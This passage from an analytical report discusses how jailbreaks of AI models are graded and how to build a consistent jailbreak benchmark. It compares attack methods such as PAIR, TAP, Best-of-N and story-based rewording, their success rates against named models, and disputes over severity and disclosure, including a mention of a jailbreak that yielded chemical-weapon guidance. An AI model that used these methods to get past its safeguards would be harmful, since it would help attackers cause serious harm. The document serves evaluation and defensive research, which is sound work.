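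The same could happen to CJS. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability indicate how soon an attack could happen, and a jailbreak can score high on both without anyone using it. Anthropic admits that every scoring method will be imperfect but argues that a rough common language is still worth having. That is a good argument for using the levels to describe jailbreaks, but a weaker one for letting a level trigger export controls automatically.

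### Companies that grade their own failures

Most outsiders who report a jailbreak have to accept the developer's judgment of its severity. FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that laboratories dispute the severity of findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers in the bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks can't see the rubric the company uses to grade their findings. One developer may also put a finding in its top category while another shows little interest in it.

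Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. They also suspect that some developers ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

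Their evidence is mostly their own experience, and people who find jailbreaks have an interest in high grades, while developers have an interest in low ones. Developers can also point out that only they see the account reviews and other defences that might stop an attacker after a jailbreak. Both are reasons to let someone else check the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert. A developer could still overrule the expert, but only with approval from its leadership, and the number of times it did so would be public. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports for the whole industry, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline for repairs. Software security has had a body that coordinates reports this way since 1988.

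Secrecy is the hardest part of these disputes. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it can be dangerous, so companies impose confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that prompts and harmful outputs should stay secret, but object to agreements that forbid any disclosure even after a fix. Such agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's new channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers warn other companies, but it doesn't pay researchers for their reports.

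Anthropic has also promised to start work on preliminary defences as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. This answers part of the complaint about timelines, but a dispute like the one in June could delay the confirmation and therefore the work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join the work. Resilient Cyber is more doubtful about a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI weaknesses, and Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project.

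In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The clearest difference is that this proposal comes from an industry association instead of one company and its partners. This could reduce the differences between developers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. It does less to address self-grading, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

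### Harms other than hacking

Anthropic designed CJS for hacking, where capability gain is unusually easy to test. Amazon's researchers knew which flaws the code contained, so Anthropic could give the same code to other models and check which flaws they found. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon this way, so graders would have to rely on experts' opinions of whether the instructions would work and how much easier they would make it to build the weapon.

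Capability gain doesn't measure some harms. A jailbroken chatbot that writes racist abuse or encourages a user to commit suicide gives nobody a new capability, so it would score zero on Anthropic's scale. The novel in JEF's tests is available in any library, and the harm is to the copyright owner. A general scale would need to account for who is harmed and how badly, and use capability gain only where the danger comes from what an attacker learns to do.

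The same jailbreak can also be trivial in one product and disastrous in another. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems without approval. An attacker who takes control of the agent may need no new knowledge, because the agent already has the access the attacker lacks. Companies could adjust a published severity score to reflect what their own systems can access, but Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

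## What a consistent benchmark would have to fix

Since 2024, researchers have tried to make attack success rates comparable by sharing automated judges and lists of requests. This only partly solves the problem, because two studies that use the same list can still rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

### What shared benchmarks already fix

HarmBench (2024) gave researchers a common list of requests and a classifier to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, from the same year, added a collection of attacks that others could rerun, with fixed settings for running them. But He et al. point out that many studies adopt the shared requests and judge while keeping each method's original search settings, so the methods still get different numbers of attempts.

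In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on HarmBench requests. Against Llama 3 8B, PAIR succeeded on 37% of requests and Best-of-N on 11%. When He and colleagues tested methods with equal budgets, also on HarmBench but against Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N beat PAIR by 96.0% to 79.5%.

Xu and colleagues want benchmarks to measure more than success rate. By their count, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by that alone. Their framework, Security Cube, scores attacks on seven measures, including how well an attack transfers to other models, how many tokens it uses and how stable it is. They measure stability as the standard deviation of the results of ten runs on the same question. A method that works nine times in ten therefore gets the same score, 0.30, as one that works once in ten, and a method that never works gets a perfect stability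 score. Best-of-N, with an average success rate of 18%, is rated more stable than ReNeLLM, which averages 67%. They rate diversity only roughly, by whether a method produces fewer than 10, 10 to 100, or more than 100 variants of a request.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that new attacks appear faster than people can add them to a benchmark. The researchers built AI agents that read a paper and write a working version of its attack in 28 minutes on average. They ran 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge, and left each attack at its default settings.

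The reproduced success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. The average absolute gap was 5.7 points, and the largest was 20. The agents got an extra round of repairs when a result was more than 10 points too low, but not when it was too high. This rule raised the average reproduced rate by roughly two points.

A model's average attack success rate also depends heavily on which attacks are included. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never worked and one worked on 94% of requests. The average for the open model gpt-oss-120b was 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time.

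MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares each system's safety before and under attack. Of the 39 unnamed systems in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 got a lower safety grade under attack, and six of those fell by two grades. The grades are coarse. Any score from 7.7% to 23.1% counts as "Good", so a system's score can almost triple without changing its grade. Version 0.5 covered only single messages in English, and MLCommons considered the judge's error rates too high for high-stakes decisions.

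Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private requests and takes its attacks from public contests that the company runs. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. On chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per contestant. In the company's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of contestants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

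Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which combines five evaluations into one score. The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the weights were two to one, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 89. Another that refuses 90% and answers 95% would score 92, although it complies with ten times as many harmful requests. The index is meant to help companies choose a model, and the second model may be better for that purpose, but the index would be a poor way to compare attacks.

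In the table, "open" marks an aspect that a benchmark's headline result leaves out.

| Benchmark | Requests | Target | Judge or success rule | Attempts | Diversity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Public list | Tester's choice | Released classifier | Each method's own | Open | Open |
| JailbreakBench | 100, public | Fixed settings | Fixed judge | Each method's own | Open | Open |
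| Fang and colleagues | AdvBench | Ten models | GPT-4o | Each method's own | Attacks sorted by type | Open |
| Xu and colleagues | HarmBench | Ten models | Automated judge | Costs reported, not equalised | Number of variants | Tokens and time |
| MLCommons, v0.5 | Own list of hazards | 39 unnamed systems | Several models combined | Single messages | Open | Open |
| Gray Swan | Private | New releases | A "break" of the safeguards | One | Open | Attacks from public contests |
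| Artificial Analysis | Harmful and harmless | Closed models through their makers, open ones without filters | Refusal or compliance | Open | Open | Access that a motivated attacker would have |

### Claude Fable 5 by several measures

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026, since revised) reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 2.72% of the time. The figure covers one run of TAP and one persuasive rewording for each of 7,826 requests. A run counts as a success if at least four of five judge models classify the response as harmful. Counting the same results in other ways gives very different figures.

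| Figure for Fable 5 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.82% | Runs of TAP or persuasion that all five judges accepted |
| 0.93% | Runs of all four kinds of attack, including fixed disguises, that at least four judges accepted |
| 2.72% | Runs of TAP or persuasion that at least four judges accepted |
| 4.45% | Runs of TAP or persuasion that at least one judge accepted |
| 5.0% to 5.4% | Requests on which TAP or persuasion succeeded, by at least four judges |
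| 9.74% | TAP runs that got a response and that at least four judges accepted |

The per-request figure is a range because both attacks may have succeeded on some of the same requests. Franco calls each run an "attempt", although one run of TAP can send the target many messages. Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt. A 3% rate per attempt would therefore mean that 3% of runs succeeded in Franco's test, but that 3% of messages succeeded in Gray Swan's.

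The zero that Timm and colleagues report for Fable 5 is a count of universal jailbreaks, not a success rate. They first tried each of 1,500 fixed attacks on eight requests per domain, and dropped an attack from a domain if it worked on fewer than four. In principle, every attack could have worked on three of the eight requests in each domain and the count would still have been zero.

The two results don't conflict, because Timm and colleagues tested fixed attacks on requests about weapons and hacking, whereas most of Franco's successes came from an adaptive search over ten broad categories of harm. Franco's rate for Fable 5 was 0.28% in cybersecurity, which both tests cover, and 21.7% in misinformation, which Timm and colleagues didn't test.

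A third figure comes from the developer, Anthropic, which reports a 99% block rate for its new filter, but only against the technique in Amazon's report. Ranking these figures would mean comparing a rate over many requests, a count of attacks and a block rate for one known technique.

The name "Fable 5" also covers several systems. Anthropic added the new hacking filter when it restored the model on 1 July, after Franco's study first appeared but before Timm and colleagues tested the model in mid-July. It changed the biology safeguards in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a filter detects a forbidden biology request, the system sends it to another model, Opus 5. A tester who receives an answer therefore has to check which model wrote it.

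### Threat model, requests and target

The following specification compares two attack methods on one chatbot, on the subject of online fraud. Its organisers begin by publishing a threat model. The attacker is a member of the public with an ordinary account, no access to the model's weights and at most 100 responses per request. An attack succeeds if a fraud investigator would consider the response correct and useful to a criminal.

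The threat model also has to state whether the attacker can send more than one message in a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models with both single messages and longer conversations, and counting both tests changed the models' ranking. Their employer, Cisco, sells security products, but the change in ranking is useful evidence regardless of which model ranks first.

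Next, the organisers collect perhaps 800 candidate requests, in proportions that match a published estimate of what fraudsters want. Two people compare each request with the developer's usage policy as it stood on a stated date, and keep the request only if both think the policy clearly forbids it. They then remove near-duplicates and requests that the chatbot answers when asked plainly. If 400 requests remain, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about five percentage points.

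A benchmark that compares several developers' models should use only requests that all of them forbid. This makes the comparison fairer but narrows it. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, and so leaves out bias, manipulation and most questions of privacy. The benchmark also needs harmless requests on similar topics. Anthropic gave Fable 5's filters a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, knowing that they would block more harmless requests. A test made up only of harmful requests would reward that choice without measuring how many more harmless requests the filters block.

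If the organisers have the model's weights, they can freeze the target by saving a copy. They can't freeze a commercial chatbot, but they can record the date, the settings and the model that wrote each response. They should also alternate between the two methods on the same days, so that an unannounced update affects both. Running the same 50 old attacks at the start and the end would reveal a large change. If 30 work at the start and only 15 at the end, the target has probably changed and the organisers should start again.

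A benchmark also has to keep the attacking model the same across tests. Otherwise, a change in the attacker can look like a change in the target, as may have happened in Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1.

### Judge and budget

The choice of judge can triple a success rate. The five models on Franco's panel judged the same 6,840 responses, all of which an earlier scorer had flagged as possible successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 20.0% of them as successes, and GPT-6 Astra Pro accepted 66.5%. Because the panel received only flagged responses, it could remove false successes but not find missed ones.

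People therefore need to label a sample of both accepted and rejected responses for every combination of target and method. If the benchmark makes one attempt per request, the organisers can use the resulting error rates to correct the success rate.

When a method gets 100 attempts, it is more reliable to check by hand every response the judge marks as a success. Each request needs only one real success, so for 400 requests people would read at most 400 real successes per method, plus the judge's false alarms. Whenever they reject a response, the search resumes where it stopped, so false alarms don't build up over many attempts or end a search early. The judge can still miss real successes, so people should also read 500 of the responses it rejected.

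Each method gets 100 responses from the target model per request, and the organisers publish its success rate at several response counts up to that limit. They count calls to an attacking model separately. As a baseline, they send each request unmodified up to 100 times.

A consistent benchmark also needs a rule for choosing a method's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a single success rate hides how much results vary between versions of one attack, and that HarmBench's standard requests and judge don't address this. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on 100 requests, each with a true success rate of 40%. If the settings' results vary independently, the best will score about 49% on average by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the setting on other requests, count those trials toward the method's total attempts, and report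 the spread across settings.

### Diversity, realism and severity

The organisers measure diversity only on confirmed successes, after removing the text of the request. They repeatedly draw 60 successes at random from each method and calculate the average number of techniques from a published list and the average Vendi score. Each measure misses different things, so a lead on both is stronger evidence than a lead on only one. If a method has fewer than 60 successes, the organisers should use a smaller sample for both methods or leave these lines of the sheet blank.

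A consistent benchmark would have to report several measures of realism separately: how readable the prompts are, whether real attackers use the method, how much human time it takes, how much money it costs, and how likely it is to be detected. Combining them into one score would require putting a dollar value on readability.

To measure severity, experts would grade a random sample of each method's successful attacks without knowing which method produced them. They would compare what the attacker gained with a dated list of other available tools. The frequency of an attack would have to come from the provider's logs and be reported separately. Multiplying severity by frequency would hide how uncertain the frequency is, and could give a single disaster the same score as a thousand minor incidents.

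### A sample results sheet

Suppose the organisers test two hypothetical methods, Anvil and Kite. Anvil uses a language model to turn each request into an elaborate story. Kite works through a library of known techniques, one per attempt, without an attacking model.

| | Anvil | Kite | Unmodified request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 1 response | 30% | 9% | 0% |
| Success after 10 responses | 46% | 38% | 4% |
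| Success after 100 responses | 55% | 71% | 21% |
| Attacker calls per request | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Real successes among 500 rejected responses | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Techniques in 60 successes | 3 | 17 | – |
| Vendi score of 60 successes | 11.2 | 8.5 | – |
| Attacks that pass a readability filter | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| Searches that set off an alarm | 18% | 74% | 70% |
| Model fees per success | $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.20 |
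| Successes graded severe, of 60 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Uses per million real conversations | 0.1 | 40 | 900 |

Anvil suits an attacker who expects to lose the account after a few suspicious messages. Kite eventually succeeds on more requests, and its lead after 100 responses may be larger than it looks because the judge missed some of its successes. An engineer would probably learn more from Kite's 17 techniques than from Anvil's three. Anvil has the higher Vendi score, but nearly all of its stories use the same trick in very different settings.

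Because both methods were tested on the same requests, the organisers can also publish how many requests both succeeded on. Suppose that after ten responses, only Anvil had succeeded on 92 requests, only Kite on 60, and both on another 92. Anvil's lead is then eight points, with a margin of error of about six. Together the two methods succeeded on 244 of the 400 requests, or 61%, compared with 46% for Anvil alone and 38% for Kite alone. A developer who tested only with Anvil would have missed the 60 requests on which only Kite succeeded.

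### Public lists and private ones

The most common objection to a standard test is that developers will train their models to pass it. Xu and colleagues checked whether exposure to HarmBench during training could explain why newer models resist attacks better, and concluded that it could be at most part of the explanation. Public tests also become less useful as models improve. Stanford AIMS Lab marks *XSTest*, a public set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

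Organisers can detect training on the public list by holding some requests back. Suppose they split 800 requests at random and publish half. If attacks succeed on 4% of the public requests and 12% of the hidden ones, the eight-point gap has a margin of error of about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gray Swan keeps its test requests private so that they stay out of training data, but anyone who tests a commercial model has to send them to the company that runs it. Unless that company agrees not to keep them, a private list is no longer fully secret after its first use.

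Outsiders can't check a private test. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* (2024) that nobody else could corroborate the results of several outside evaluators, and that a British government institute had published results for five unnamed models. Readers couldn't tell whether a secret list of questions contained as many permitted ones as the list that Chouldechova and colleagues audited.

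Rotating the requests helps with both problems. The organisers publish a digital fingerprint of the whole list at the start, which lets anyone detect later changes without revealing the requests. Every year they retire a third of the requests, publish them with the responses and verdicts, and write replacements. Outsiders can then audit each batch, though a year or more late.

The new requests may be harder or easier than the old ones, which would look like a change in the models. Testing both sets on a saved copy of an open model can reveal this, because its behaviour stays the same. If attacks on the saved model succeed for half of the requests in each set, the sets are about equally hard. If attacks on a commercial model then succeed for 4% of the old requests and 12% of the new ones, that model has probably trained on the old ones.

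### Ageing attacks and the search for new ones

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date sooner than a list of requests because developers learn to block attacks that become public. Fang and colleagues have made it easy to add new attacks, but a reconstruction can be weaker than the original. For five attacks, the versions their agents built averaged 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the inventors' code. A benchmark that relied on papers alone could therefore make a new attack look weak because of a poor reconstruction.

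Adding attacks also changes what an average means, so organisers should report results for a permanent core of attacks separately from those for recent additions. As stronger attacking models appear, organisers need to replace the programs that adapt their attacks. Running the old and new attackers side by side for one round would show how much of any change in results comes from the new attacker.

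The objection that standard tests discourage open-ended search is harder to answer. If publications and sales depend on benchmark scores, researchers will work on what the benchmark measures, and nobody will look for failures that no list of forbidden requests covers, such as careless medical advice. Better tests can't solve this, because a test can only measure what its author has already thought of.

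A benchmark's funders could at least reserve a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a quarter, for testers who have no list of requests and don't report a success rate. Their discoveries would supply requests and techniques for the next rotation. Gray Swan already uses attacks from its contests in its benchmarks, but the contests give contestants particular targets, so they only partly substitute for free exploration.

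### Who should run it

Developers know their systems best but have a stake in the results. The existing outside organisers also have ties to the industry. Industry partners helped Artificial Analysis choose which harms to test, and its launch partners include Nvidia and Microsoft, which also make models. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but its tracker includes a model with Gray Swan's name in the label. These ties are a reason to prefer tests that others can repeat, though they don't show that any result is wrong.

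Government testers have less commercial interest in the results, but they often publish little. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account comes from the company whose product was tested, and it includes no attack success rate or threat model.

Dividing the work would reduce the need to trust any one organisation. One group could write and store the requests, another could run the attacks, and a third could label the responses without knowing which method produced them. A second team should also repeat the test on 100 of the requests, using a saved copy of an open model. If the two teams' rates differed by much more than chance would explain, the written procedure would be missing something important, which each tester had to decide.

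Even an independent benchmark has limited use if developers can choose whether to take part. When Kaiyom and colleagues looked for published HarmBench results in 2024, they found full, current results for only three of the prominent models they listed, all three from OpenAI. Companies that choose their own tests will tend to choose ones on which they do well, so regulators or large customers would have to require a common one.
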